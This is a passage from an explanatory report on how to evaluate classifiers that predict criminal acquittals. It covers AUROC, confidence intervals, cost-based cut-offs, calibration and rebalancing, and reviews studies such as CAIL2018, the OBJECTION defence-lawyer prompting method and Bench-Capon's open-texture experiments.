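*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the older warning that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, since many false positives may still amount to a low false positive rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, because neither measures its goal of finding as many positives as possible while limiting the share of detections that are false.

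All sides of this dispute have the arithmetic right. AUROC is better for comparing how well models rank cases, especially across courts with different acquittal rates. Someone who needs to know what share of predicted acquittals are correct should use the precision at the planned cut-off and the court's own acquittal rate, and does not need the area under either curve.

In criminal law, AUROC can be inflated by cases that are easy to classify. Richardson and colleagues found that it stays constant only if the added negative cases resemble the existing ones, and rises if they are easy. In the earlier example of 100 trials, 20 of which ended in acquittal, and 300 guilty pleas, a model might have an AUROC of 0.60 on the trials and rank every guilty plea below every acquittal. Its AUROC on all 400 defendants would then be (80 × 0.60 + 300) / 380 = 0.92, although it is no better at sorting contested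 trials. AUPRC would be the same with or without the pleas. A model can also get a high pooled AUROC by distinguishing between charges with different acquittal rates, so evaluators should compute AUROC within charge types as well.

### How little 50 acquittals can establish

A test set of 1,000 defendants seems large, but only the 50 acquittals count towards the false guilty rate. Another 50 from the same court would give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed one:

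[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases it comes from, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Model B mislabelled 20 of 50 acquittals, so p = 0.40 and n = 50, and the interval for the share of acquittals it misses runs from 28% to 54%. Its false acquittal rate, measured on 950 convictions, has a much narrower interval, 8% to 12%. Separation, which combines the two rates, lies between roughly 0.36 and 0.63, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the acquittals.

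Dividing the data by charge makes the estimates even less certain. If one charge accounts for 10 of the acquittals and the model wrongly predicts conviction in 4 of them, the interval for its false guilty rate is 17% to 69%. Even if the model predicts all 10 correctly, the rate could be as high as 28%.

Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, which at a 5% acquittal rate means 2,000 to 4,000 defendants. With 200 acquittals and an observed rate of 40%, the interval is still 33% to 47%. (How much precision an official approval would require is a separate matter.)

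The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 50 acquittals come from 20 trials with several defendants each, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a model tends to get co-defendants right or wrong together. Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw whole groups of related cases at random with replacement, recompute the rate, and repeat this at least a thousand times. They then report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

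### Choosing a cut-off

The usual cut-off of one half is right for someone who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost, even if the other outcome is more probable.

Suppose a false conviction costs ten times as much as a false acquittal, and correct predictions cost nothing. Let p be the probability of conviction. Predicting conviction is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 10(1 − p). Predicting acquittal is wrong with probability p, at a cost of 1. Conviction is the cheaper prediction when

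10(1 − p) < p, which means p > 10/11, or about 91%.

With any other ratio r in place of 10, the cut-off is r / (r + 1).

The cut-off cannot be read as a standard of proof, even though the ten-to-one ratio matches the English jurist William Blackstone's statement that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Blackstone was writing about guilt, while the model estimates the probability of a court's verdict. The costs must therefore come from a decision that depends on the verdict, such as a defence office choosing which cases deserve extra work. In that setting, a "false conviction" means neglecting a case that could have ended in acquittal, and a "false acquittal" means doing extra work on a case that ends in conviction anyway.

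If a false conviction counts ten times as much as a false acquittal, Model A's weighted error total is 50 × 10 = 500 and Model B's is 20 × 10 + 95 = 295. Predicting acquittal for everyone would give a total of 950. Model B has the lowest total of the three as long as a false conviction counts between about 3.2 and 43 times as much as a false acquittal. If both errors count equally, Model A has the lowest total, and it also has the highest accuracy.

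Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as net benefit. If the office gives extra attention to every defendant whose probability of acquittal is at least t, then

net benefit = CA/N − (FA/N) × t/(1 − t)

where N is the number of defendants. At ten to one, t is 1/11 and the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/10. If Model B's 125 predicted acquittals are the defendants above that cut-off, its net benefit is 0.030 − 0.0095 = 0.0205. This is as useful as finding 20.5 acquittals per 1,000 defendants without any wasted work. Giving nobody extra attention scores 0, giving it to everyone scores −0.045, and a perfect model would score 0.05. Repeating the calculation for a range of cut-offs gives a decision curve, which is helpful when the people involved do not agree on the costs.

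Some researchers choose the cut-off that maximises separation. Van Calster and colleagues object that this ignores how bad each kind of error actually is. In the example, one percentage point of the false guilty rate is half a defendant, and one point of the false acquittal rate is 9.5 defendants. Separation gives both the same weight, so maximising it treats one false guilty prediction as being as bad as 19 false acquittal predictions. That ratio comes from the court's low acquittal rate, which is not a reason to consider one error worse than the other.

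When one kind of error is weighted more heavily than the other, a model with wrong probabilities can be more accurate than a model with correct ones. Suppose wrongly predicting a conviction counts ten times as much as wrongly predicting an acquittal, so that a model predicts conviction only when its probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose also that 100 defendants each have a true 85% chance of conviction. A model that reports 85% predicts acquittal for all of them and is right about 15. A model that wrongly reports 95% predicts conviction for all of them and is right about 85. But the weighted errors total about 85 for the first model and 150 for the second.

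Statisticians call a metric proper if, on average, no model can beat the one with the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues assessed whether 32 metrics were proper and had a clear purpose, and found that only F1 failed both criteria. They also found, using real data, that recalibrating a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer improved all the strictly proper metrics but made nearly all the summary metrics based on classifications at the chosen cut-off markedly worse.

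Moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another without changing how the cases are ranked. If the margins that Wang and colleagues use for language models behave like log-odds, a cut-off of 10/11 corresponds to a margin of ln 10, or about 2.3. In the earlier felling example, with invented margins of 2.0 for 10 cubic metres and 0.5 for 3, both versions would be classified as convictions at the old cut-off of zero but as acquittals at the new one.

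### Checking the probabilities

A cut-off based on how serious each type of error is only works if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose Model B predicted its 125 acquittals using the ordinary cut-off of one half. It would then have given each of those defendants at least a 50% chance of acquittal, but only 24% of them were acquitted. Model B would be badly calibrated, and applying a cut-off of 1/11 to its probabilities would select far too many cases.

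The simplest check compares the observed number of acquittals with the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities of acquittal. If the probabilities add up to 200 and the court acquitted 50, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.25, and the model overestimates acquittal fourfold on average. A model with a ratio of 1 can still be poorly calibrated, because probabilities that are too high in one part of the range can offset others that are too low.

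The calibration slope tests whether a model's probabilities are too extreme (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*). To calculate it, the researcher fits a logistic regression that predicts the real outcomes from the log-odds of the model's probabilities. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average.

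A calibration plot gives more detail. Researchers group defendants by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with the share acquitted. Among defendants with a predicted 20% chance of acquittal, about 20% should have been acquitted. With 50 acquittals split over ten groups, several groups will contain one or none, and the plot changes with the choice of groups. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with a confidence band. They advise against relying on a statistical test of calibration, because a poorly calibrated model can pass the test if the sample is small.

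A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. A version of Model A that gave every defendant a 95% chance of conviction would be perfectly calibrated on this test set, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

The overall ratio of observed to expected acquittals can hide large errors for particular charges. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 defendants a 5% chance of acquittal. Half are charged with theft and half with assault, so the model expects 25 acquittals for each charge. The court acquits 5 of the theft defendants and 45 of the assault defendants. The observed-to-expected ratio is then 0.2 for theft and 1.8 for assault, although the overall ratio is 1. Van Calster and colleagues recommend separate calibration plots for such subgroups. For charges with few acquittals, there is usually only enough data to report the observed-to-expected ratio with an interval.

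Calibration cannot be computed in the same way for acquitted and convicted defendants separately, because everyone in each group had the same outcome. Researchers can instead plot the distribution of predicted probabilities for each group. The plots show how close the 20 acquittals that Model B missed were to the cut-off. If they were close, a different cut-off might recover many of them, but no reasonable cut-off would if the model had predicted a 99% chance of conviction.

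The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. It reflects both ranking and calibration. At this base rate, the score is hard to interpret on its own, because Model A gets 0.05 if it predicts a 100% chance of conviction for everyone and 0.0475 if it predicts 95%, both close to the perfect score of 0. Dividing a model's Brier score by that of the constant 95% prediction and subtracting the result from 1 gives a scaled score, which is 0 for the constant prediction and 1 for a perfect model.

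### How rebalancing distorts probabilities

Even when researchers balance only the training data, whether by copying acquittals, using SMOTE or removing convictions, the model learns from data in which half of all defendants are acquitted. Class weights have much the same effect. In logistic regression, giving each acquittal a weight of 19 is exactly equivalent to including it 19 times in the training data.

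Elkan derives how a probability should change when the base rate does. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × [a′/(1 − a′)] / [a/(1 − a)]

where a is the acquittal rate in the training data and a′ is the rate in the court. Going from 50% to 5% divides the odds by 19. A predicted 50% chance of acquittal becomes 5%, and 86% becomes 24%. The cut-off of 1/11 for the real court corresponds to about 66% in the balanced model's probabilities. The correction requires that acquitted cases look the same in both populations, and convicted cases too.

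Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the distortion with logistic regression on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. The predicted log-odds of malignancy needed an average correction of only 0.06 without balancing, but were 1.32 to 1.50 too high on average with it. Elkan's formula predicts an increase of about 1.44 when the base rate is raised from the 19.2% in their training data to 50%, so nearly all of the distortion came from the artificial base rate.

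Models trained on balanced data found more of the malignant tumours. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the models trained on unbalanced data found only about 30% of them. But lowering the cut-off to 19.2% had a similar effect to balancing. With either approach, the models found 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign ones. In simulations covering 24 scenarios, balancing did not systematically improve AUROC.

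These results are for logistic regression with at most 24 variables, which is very different from a neural network or a text classifier that uses thousands of phrases. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which several types of model were calibrated as well or better without over- or undersampling. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tests models built from many decision trees, is more favorable to SMOTE. It finds that SMOTE slightly worsens calibration but typically improves ranking enough to justify the loss. Removing convictions did far more damage, and the damage grew steeply with imbalance. In a training set of 50 acquittals and 950 convictions, balancing the classes this way would discard 900 convictions.

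How good rebalancing looks also depends on the metric. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* counts how often new methods beat plain SMOTE in the papers that introduced them. Excluding ties, the new methods won 83% of the comparisons on AUC but only 57% (62 of 109) on precision. Reporting only AUC and recall can therefore hide an increase in convictions wrongly predicted as acquittals.

Researchers can start as Elkan recommends, by training on the data as they are and then setting the cut-off according to how serious each type of error is. If balancing helps a particular model rank cases better, they can balance the training data and then correct the predicted probabilities using separate data that have not been balanced.

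### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues consider four items essential for medical models: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the probabilities for each outcome. They regard error rates as optional extras. For legal-outcome classifiers the false guilty rate belongs in the minimum, because a tendency to predict conviction shows up there first and because many prompted language models return only a verdict. A reader needs at least:

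1. The four counts, named by verdict, and the acquittal rates of the test set and of the court where someone might use the model. Published false guilty rates often come without these counts, and readers can compute every single-cut-off metric from them.
2. The false guilty rate, the false acquittal rate and separation, with confidence intervals that allow for related cases, next to the results of always predicting conviction.
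3. The share of predicted acquittals that are correct at the court's own acquittal rate.
4. AUROC with its interval, for all cases and for each charge that has enough acquittals.
5. A calibration plot on unbalanced data, observed-to-expected ratios by charge, and the distribution of probabilities for acquitted and convicted defendants. If the model returns only a verdict, the paper should state that items 4 and 5 are not available.
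6. The cut-off, the cost ratio behind it, and the total cost or net benefit over a range of other ratios. The researchers should fix the cut-off before they open the test set.

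## What tests with real acquittals have found

Researchers can only measure a false guilty rate on a test set that includes acquittals, and the largest collection of criminal cases, *CAIL2018*, has practically none. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 documents on China's official judgment website. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and used pattern matching to label each one with the articles of law that the court applied, the charge and the prison term. This left 2,676,075 cases, with no label for a not guilty verdict.

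The team also removed the first 102 articles of China's Criminal Law from the labels, because they do not concern particular charges. Those articles include the rules on self-defence, necessity and mental illness, the main grounds for acquitting someone who did the act. Even without these filters, the dataset would have had few acquittals. Caixin Global reported that courts across China acquitted 819 defendants in 2018.

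### Why a model may be unable to acquit

The final layer of a classifier computes one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the labels are 202 charges, all of the probability goes to charges. For the man who felled only 3 cubic metres of timber, the model can lower the probability of illegal logging only by raising the probability of other charges. A language model that writes its answer could in principle write "innocent", but fine-tuning on convictions gives it no examples of that answer.

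The usual scores don't reveal the problem, because the test cases are convictions too. One of Xiao and colleagues' neural networks predicted the right charge in 97.6% of test cases, but its average recall across charges was 21.4%, since the ten most common charges make up 79.0% of the cases. Missing rare charges lowers average recall, but failing to predict acquittals can't lower any score when the test data contain none.

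An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, tried to fill the gap with cases that Chinese prosecutors had dropped. Many had ended for reasons unrelated to innocence, such as the suspect's death, so two law graduates read them and kept the 462 in which the suspect was innocent. One example is a bus passenger arrested for theft after picking up a stranger's wallet to return it. The best model trained on the enlarged dataset had an accuracy of 91.0%, but only about 92 of the innocent cases were in the test set, so they hardly affect that figure.

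In a separate test, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one required element of the crime from the texts of convictions. A BERT classifier still predicted the original charge in 87% of cases without the sentences on mental state and in 70% without those on conduct. The deletions raised the probability that the models assigned to "innocent", but usually not enough to change the prediction. This test probably exaggerates the problem. If a text still describes how a man hid and sold a stolen phone, a reader can infer his intent without a sentence about it.

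### The same neglect at the human rights court

At the European Court of Human Rights the accused is a state, so the closest thing to an acquittal is a ruling that the state did not violate an article of the Convention. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel point out in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2023) that researchers had mostly ignored these rulings. In the usual datasets, each article gets a 1 if the court found a violation and a 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean either that the court rejected the claim or that the applicant never made it.

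Valvoda and colleagues separated the two meanings and trained one classifier to predict violations and another to predict rejected claims. A BERT model reached an F1 of 75.06 for violations and 6.62 for rejected claims. A version of BERT trained on legal text scored 10.09 on rejected claims, still below the 11.12 from random guessing.

Rejected claims were less common in the training data, but that doesn't fully explain the result. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the data had more rejected claims (1,197) than violations (1,031), and the simple classifiers did not identify a single rejected claim correctly. Valvoda and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test directly, that successful claims tend to resemble earlier successful ones, while each unsuccessful claim fails for its own reason. A classifier that looks for similarities would then have little to learn from the unsuccessful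 claims.

Their best model for rejected claims predicts in two steps. It estimates the probability that the applicant invoked an article, then the probability of a violation if so, and calculates

p(claim rejected) = p(claimed) × [1 − p(violation, if claimed)]

This raised the F1 for rejected claims to 24.01. Valvoda and colleagues do not believe the model learned anything about law. It relies on claims being easy to predict and on every claim without a violation being a rejected one.

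### Teaching models with invented acquittals

To create the missing criminal cases, Zhang and colleagues took convictions from existing Chinese datasets, had a language model rewrite the facts so that the defendant should go free, and had people check the results. The rewriting followed the three stages of analysis in German-influenced criminal law: offence, unlawfulness (which self-defence can rule out) and culpability (which insanity can rule out).

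They then tested language models specialised in law. One of them, DISC-LawLLM, was right about 61.07% of the guilty cases and 0% of the not-guilty ones. An answer to a guilty case counted as right only if it named the correct charge, so the other 38.93% were not acquittals, and in many of them the model named the wrong charge. Half the test cases were guilty and half were innocent, so its overall accuracy was 30.54%. If only 5% of the cases had been acquittals, its accuracy would have been 58%, and its inability to acquit would have been easy to miss.

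Fine-tuning on the rewritten cases teaches a model to predict acquittals. Jeong and Lee repeated Zhang and colleagues' method with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On rewritten cases from CAIL2018, the fine-tuned model had a false guilty rate of 9.29% and a false acquittal rate of 27.14%.

But the model may have learned to recognise the rewriting. Jeong and Lee show one of the invented cases, in which a man suspects his wife of an affair and chokes her to death. In the innocent version, he chokes her "for the purpose of preventing her from jumping off the building". He continues until she stops reacting, then locks the door and leaves, thinking she has fallen asleep. A model could learn to predict acquittal from such an explicit statement of a good purpose, which real texts rarely contain. A court would also probably still convict this man of some offence.

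### Predicting real acquittals from indictments

Taiwan publishes both indictments and verdicts, so researchers there can test how well models predict real acquittals from a document written before the trial. Chien, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Prosecutorial Outcome Prediction with LoRA and QLoRA*, matched 336,773 indictments to the verdicts of first-instance courts. About 3,300 of these cases, or 1%, ended in acquittal. Another 28,000 ended in dismissal and 500 in an exemption from punishment.

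The models had to predict whether the defendant would be punished and, if not, for which of these reasons. Their micro-F1 was between 0.90 and 0.92, while always predicting punishment would score about 0.905. Their macro-F1 was below 0.39, compared with about 0.24 for always predicting punishment, so the models learned something about the rarer outcomes, though perhaps mostly about dismissals, which are far more common than acquittals.

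Chien and colleagues also looked at individual errors. In one case, a court acquitted a defendant of false accusation and weapon possession for lack of evidence, but the model, which had only the indictment, predicted guilt. In another, the court exempted a defendant from punishment because of a mental illness that no model could have detected from the indictment, which never mentioned it.

An earlier study from the same group, *New Horizons of Legal Judgement Predication via Multi-Task Learning and LoRA* (Sun, Chang and Chien, 2023), reported a much higher macro-F1, up to 0.957, on the same kind of task with 356,588 Taiwanese cases. Because macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the four possible outcomes, 0.957 requires an F1 of at least 0.83 for acquittals. It is hard to see how a model could achieve this from indictments, since courts often acquit because of what happens to the evidence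 at trial. The later scores are more believable, but the reason for the difference is unclear.

### A defence lawyer for the model

Jeong and Lee tested models on 2,121 real acquittals and 1,291 convictions from South Korea. They argue that models lean towards conviction because the facts in judgments mostly follow the prosecution's account. Their system, OBJECTION, is meant to correct this without further training. It uses one language model as both judge and defence lawyer.

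The model first extracts four things from the facts: who acted, who or what the act affected, what the person did, and what the text reveals about the person's state of mind. It then goes through the three stages and predicts acquittal at the first one that favours the defendant. At each stage:

1. The judge gives an initial answer with reasons.
2. The lawyer reads the answer and looks for reasonable doubt, quoting the facts in support, or replies that there is no objection.
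3. The judge reads both and decides again, and is supposed to accept only defence points that fit the facts.

Jeong and Lee illustrate this with a case from 2019. A 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards returned to the defendant's home with a knife and stabbed at him. Somebody took the knife away, and the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice. The man died. The judge at first found the force excessive because the danger had ended when the man lost the knife. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the restraint had lasted only until the police came. The judge then accepted self-defence, although the lawyer had introduced no new facts.

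The table compares OBJECTION with other methods on the Korean judgments, with every method using Qwen-2.5-7B. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer, and in Debate-Feedback, several copies of the model discuss the case. Jeong and Lee report the two error rates, and separation is calculated from these as 1 minus their sum.

| Method | False guilty rate | False acquittal rate | Separation |
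|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on invented acquittals | 82.93% | 50.12% | −0.33 |
| Extraction and three stages, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% | 0.06 |
| Self-Refine | 86.28% | 2.87% | 0.11 |
| Debate-Feedback | 42.95% | 5.34% | 0.52 |
| OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% | 0.52 |

Jeong and Lee's main result is that OBJECTION lowers the false guilty rate from 82.93% to 16.69%. But it also predicts acquittal for almost a third of the convicted defendants, and its separation is practically the same as Debate-Feedback's. With the same error rates in a court that convicts 950 of 1,000 defendants, OBJECTION would find about 42 of the 50 acquittals and wrongly predict acquittal for about 297 convicted defendants. Debate-Feedback would find about 29 acquittals and wrongly predict 51. OBJECTION is the better choice in such a court only if missing an acquittal is at least 19 times as bad as wrongly predicting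 one.

Jeong and Lee defend the imbalance by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible, while a false acquittal can be corrected. That argument applies to verdicts, which they do not propose the system should give. For a tool that helps lawyers find overlooked innocence, the 297 wrong predictions mainly create extra work.

OBJECTION had a clearer advantage with two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Its separation on the Korean cases was 0.35 with Llama and 0.34 with Gemma, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for the best alternatives. With Llama, its false guilty rate was higher than that of the version without a lawyer (46.39% compared with 36.73%), but its false acquittal rate was lower (19.05% compared with 45.08%). A method that only made models more likely to acquit would not have produced this result.

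### Better judgement or a lower bar for acquittal

Jeong and Lee tested more variants, all using Qwen-2.5-7B, on two sets of Chinese cases with invented acquittals, one based on CAIL2018 and the other on the ELAM dataset. Each entry below gives the false guilty rate, the false acquittal rate and, in bold, the separation.

| Variant | CAIL cases | ELAM cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no stages | 29.64%, 70.36%, **0.00** | not reported |
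| Extraction and three stages | 53.21%, 3.93%, **0.43** | 56.40%, 5.60%, **0.38** |
| OBJECTION | 10.71%, 33.93%, **0.55** | 23.20%, 21.60%, **0.55** |
| OBJECTION minus the lawyer | 27.86%, 37.14%, **0.35** | 38.80%, 2.00%, **0.59** |
| OBJECTION with a neutral critic | 55.71%, 5.71%, **0.39** | 56.40%, 2.00%, **0.42** |
| Fine-tuned model | 9.29%, 27.14%, **0.64** | 47.60%, 2.40%, **0.50** |
| Fine-tuned model plus lawyer | 0.00%, 98.93%, **0.01** | 0.40%, 99.60%, **0.00** |

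The plain model predicted acquittal for 70.36% of both guilty and innocent defendants, so its answers were no better than chance and showed no guilty bias. Leading it through the three stages alone made it predict guilt even less often, with a false guilty rate of 17.86% and a false acquittal rate of 78.21%. It became much more likely to predict guilt only when the prompt included the extracted points about the act, the people involved and the state of mind. The false guilty rate then rose to 56.07% without the stages and 53.21% with them. The prompt can therefore create or reverse a language model's guilty bias.

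*Judge AI* (2026) had a GPT model decide an appeal against a conviction, with precedents that called for either upholding or reversing it. When the precedents called for reversal, the model reversed more often than human judges did, although the difference was not statistically significant. The model therefore did not simply defend convictions regardless of the law.

The last row of the table shows why a false guilty rate is meaningless on its own. With the lawyer added, the fine-tuned model wrongly convicted only 0.40% of the innocent ELAM defendants, the lowest rate on that dataset, but it also acquitted 99.60% of the guilty ones. Jeong and Lee's significance tests have the same weakness because they included only innocent defendants. OBJECTION significantly lowered the false guilty rate in 20 of 27 comparisons, but a program that acquitted everyone would do even better on these tests.

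The lawyer's own contribution is uncertain. Removing it from OBJECTION lowered separation on the CAIL cases from 0.55 to 0.35 but raised it on the ELAM cases from 0.55 to 0.59, a difference small enough to be chance. With the lawyer, OBJECTION correctly acquitted 16 more of every 100 innocent defendants in ELAM but wrongly acquitted 20 more of every 100 guilty ones, so the lawyer mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Jeong and Lee partly acknowledge this when they write that the lawyer "shifts where the decision boundary sits".

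A higher separation also does not show that a model has become better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones, because separation changes when the cut-off moves. If the model's underlying scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates on the CAIL cases correspond to an AUROC of 0.88 for both OBJECTION and the version with extraction and three stages. The entire rise in separation from 0.43 to 0.55 could therefore have come from a lower threshold for acquittal. On the Korean judgments, the same calculation gives 0.57 for the version without a lawyer, 0.85 for OBJECTION and 0.90 for Debate-Feedback, so both methods seem to have made the model better at telling the groups apart there.

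Nobody has checked the assumption behind these estimates, since the systems return only a verdict. Researchers could test it with the margins that Wang and colleagues use, by moving the cut-off of the version without a lawyer until its false guilty rate matches OBJECTION's and then comparing the false acquittal rates.

Jeong and Lee also tried a milder lawyer. The F1 scores they report for it imply a separation of about 0.62 on the CAIL cases and 0.64 on the ELAM cases, both higher than with the standard lawyer. It was the best setting for those cases, where the acquittals are invented, but not for the Korean judgments, where they are real. Its false guilty rate on the Korean judgments was 58.84%, so its separation there cannot be above 0.41.

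Some of the acquittals came from labels that contradicted the model's own reasoning. OBJECTION wrongly acquitted 404 of the convicted Korean defendants, 370 of them at the first stage. In roughly 68% of those 370 cases, the model wrote that the act met the definition of the offence but gave the label "no". The same error could also have produced correct acquittals, but Jeong and Lee do not count such cases. OBJECTION also often reached the right verdict on the wrong ground in the Korean cases, where its macro-F1 for identifying the correct legal stage was only 0.47, compared with 0.82 on the CAIL cases.

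Experienced police investigators rated the lawyer's arguments in 50 Korean cases at 4.42 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.87 for those of Debate-Feedback. This is good evidence that the arguments are relevant and stick to the facts. But a convincing defence can lead the model to acquit a guilty defendant, and Jeong and Lee found that the model often gave too much weight to claims of self-defence in fights where both sides took part.

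### What the Korean numbers can't separate

Several things changed between the 82.93% and 16.69% results. The fine-tuned model learned from Chinese cases with invented acquittals and was tested on Korean cases with real ones, so the law, the style of the documents and probably the language also differed. Jeong and Lee attribute the failure to artificial cues of innocence, which is plausible, but the only evidence from Chinese cases alone is the drop in separation from 0.64 on CAIL to 0.50 on ELAM, and the ELAM acquittals are invented too. A test on real Chinese acquittals, or fine-tuning on real Korean ones, would show how much of the failure comes from the invented cases.

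The fine-tuned model's separation of −0.33 is also puzzling. It predicted conviction for 83% of the acquitted defendants but only 50% of the convicted ones. With this many cases, a model that had learned nothing useful would score within about 0.03 of zero. The texts of the two groups must therefore differ systematically, and the model linked that difference to the wrong verdicts. The difference could be legally relevant, or it could come from how Jeong and Lee collected the cases.

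Jeong and Lee's appendix on the dataset raises doubts about how they collected the cases. It explains how they searched for acquittals, but not how they chose the convictions or extracted the facts from each judgment. They describe the input as the prosecution's charges, but in the case of the driver whose passenger died after a fight, the text states that the driver grappled with the passenger "to restrain the victim while being assaulted". A prosecutor is unlikely to describe the accused that way, but a court that had accepted self-defence might. If the acquittals contain the court's findings and the convictions contain the charges, a model can tell them apart by their wording. Jeong and Lee report no check for such leakage.

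The keywords also shaped the kinds of acquittal in the dataset. Jeong and Lee write that insufficient evidence dominates the acquittals at the offence stage, but the phrase for lack of proof accounts for only 189 of those 1,464 cases. They found most of the others through keywords for specific legal issues, such as whether a borrower had committed fraud or merely failed to repay a debt. Such facts are more likely to appear in the text than a witness's loss of credibility. This could help explain why OBJECTION found 83% of the acquittals at this stage, and it suggests the rate would be lower in a court where most acquittals depend on the evidence.

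OBJECTION's false guilty rate was similar for all three grounds of acquittal, between 13% and 17%, including grounds that the lawyer's instructions do not mention. Jeong and Lee see this as a sign that the method generalises. However, a similar fall across all three grounds would also be expected if the system had simply become more likely to acquit.

All three open models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so these error rates say little about current systems. Jeong and Lee did test two commercial models from 2025, but they leave out the false acquittal rates. The false guilty rates were:

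| Model | Dataset | No lawyer | Debate-Feedback | OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | CAIL | 40.36% | 30.84% | 21.43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Korean | 59.71% | 54.92% | 58.46% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | CAIL | 51.07% | 42.63% | 36.07% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Korean | 76.75% | 68.41% | 61.95% |

On the Korean cases, the lawyer barely changed GPT-4.1-mini's false guilty rate. The false acquittal rates needed to calculate separation for these models are not available, but separation cannot exceed 1 minus the false guilty rate. GPT-4.1-mini with OBJECTION therefore has a separation of at most 0.42, below the 0.52 of the much smaller Qwen model. One possible reason is that the commercial models less often gave a label that contradicted their reasons, in which case part of Qwen's low false guilty rate came from such slips.

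A version of the data is now public, but it differs from the one that produced these results. *Natural Innocent* has 3,200 cases from 2004 to 2025 instead of 3,412, and 98 acquittals for lack of culpability instead of 226. It comes with a training set of 2,560 cases. A classifier trained on only the charges in those cases would show whether acquittals and convictions differ in their mix of offences, and one trained on word counts would show how well wording alone can separate them.

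## Testing on near-identical facts

Suppose a test set covers two offences. Offence X has 1,000 cases with 20 acquittals (2%), and offence Y has 1,000 cases with 400 acquittals (40%). Suppose also that a model uses only the offence from the text, and gives every X defendant a 2% chance of acquittal and every Y defendant a 40% chance.

Pairing each of the 420 acquitted defendants with each of the 1,580 convicted ones gives 663,600 comparisons. In 392,000 of them, the acquitted defendant faced charge Y and the convicted one charge X, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 259,600, both faced the same charge and the model's scores tie, which counts as half right. So

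AUROC = (392,000 + 259,600/2) / 663,600 = 0.79

Within either offence every comparison is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

This model also does well on other overall measures, even though it uses no facts about what anyone did. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 1/11, it predicts acquittal for everyone charged with Y, which gives a false guilty rate of 5%, a false acquittal rate of 38% and a separation of 0.57, higher than the 0.52 that OBJECTION reached on the Korean judgments.

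This is why evaluators need a separate AUROC for each charge. An average weighted by the number of comparisons would be misleading because Y supplies 92% of them. AUROC is also very uncertain when acquittals are rare. With 20 acquittals and 980 convictions, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 0.37 and 0.63.

Even among cases with the same charge, a model can score well without using the decisive facts. If courts acquit more often after bar fights than after attacks at home, a model can rank assault cases fairly well by the setting alone. A paired test prevents this by keeping the setting the same in both cases.

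### Accurate without learning the law

In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Applicants had to be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid four of their last five contributions, be married to the patient, not be absent from the UK and have little capital. The sixth condition was that the hospital had to be near for an in-patient and far away for an out-patient. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which qualified for the benefit, and included 52 irrelevant variables.

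Three neural networks scored between 98.75% and 99.25% on new cases. Bench-Capon then tested the age condition by varying the applicant's age from 0 to 100 while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks granted the benefit at practically any age, and the third set the threshold far too low. All three ignored the condition about the hospital's distance.

They could do this because most of the rejected applicants failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon designed each of the 1,200 rejected cases to break one condition and filled in the rest at random. A network that checks only four conditions catches the 800 cases designed to break one of those four. If a random value satisfies a condition half the time, only 1 in 16 of the other 400 cases passes all four. That leaves 25 errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99%.

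The same networks scored between 72% and 77% on cases that failed exactly one condition. After Bench-Capon retrained them on cases of this kind, the smallest network took age and distance into account, although it still set the pensionable age about 15 years too low. Its score on the original test was 99.25% both before and after retraining, so that test did not reveal the improvement.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases. Accuracy rose to 99.8%, but it was still between 60% and 65% on cases that depended only on age and sex.

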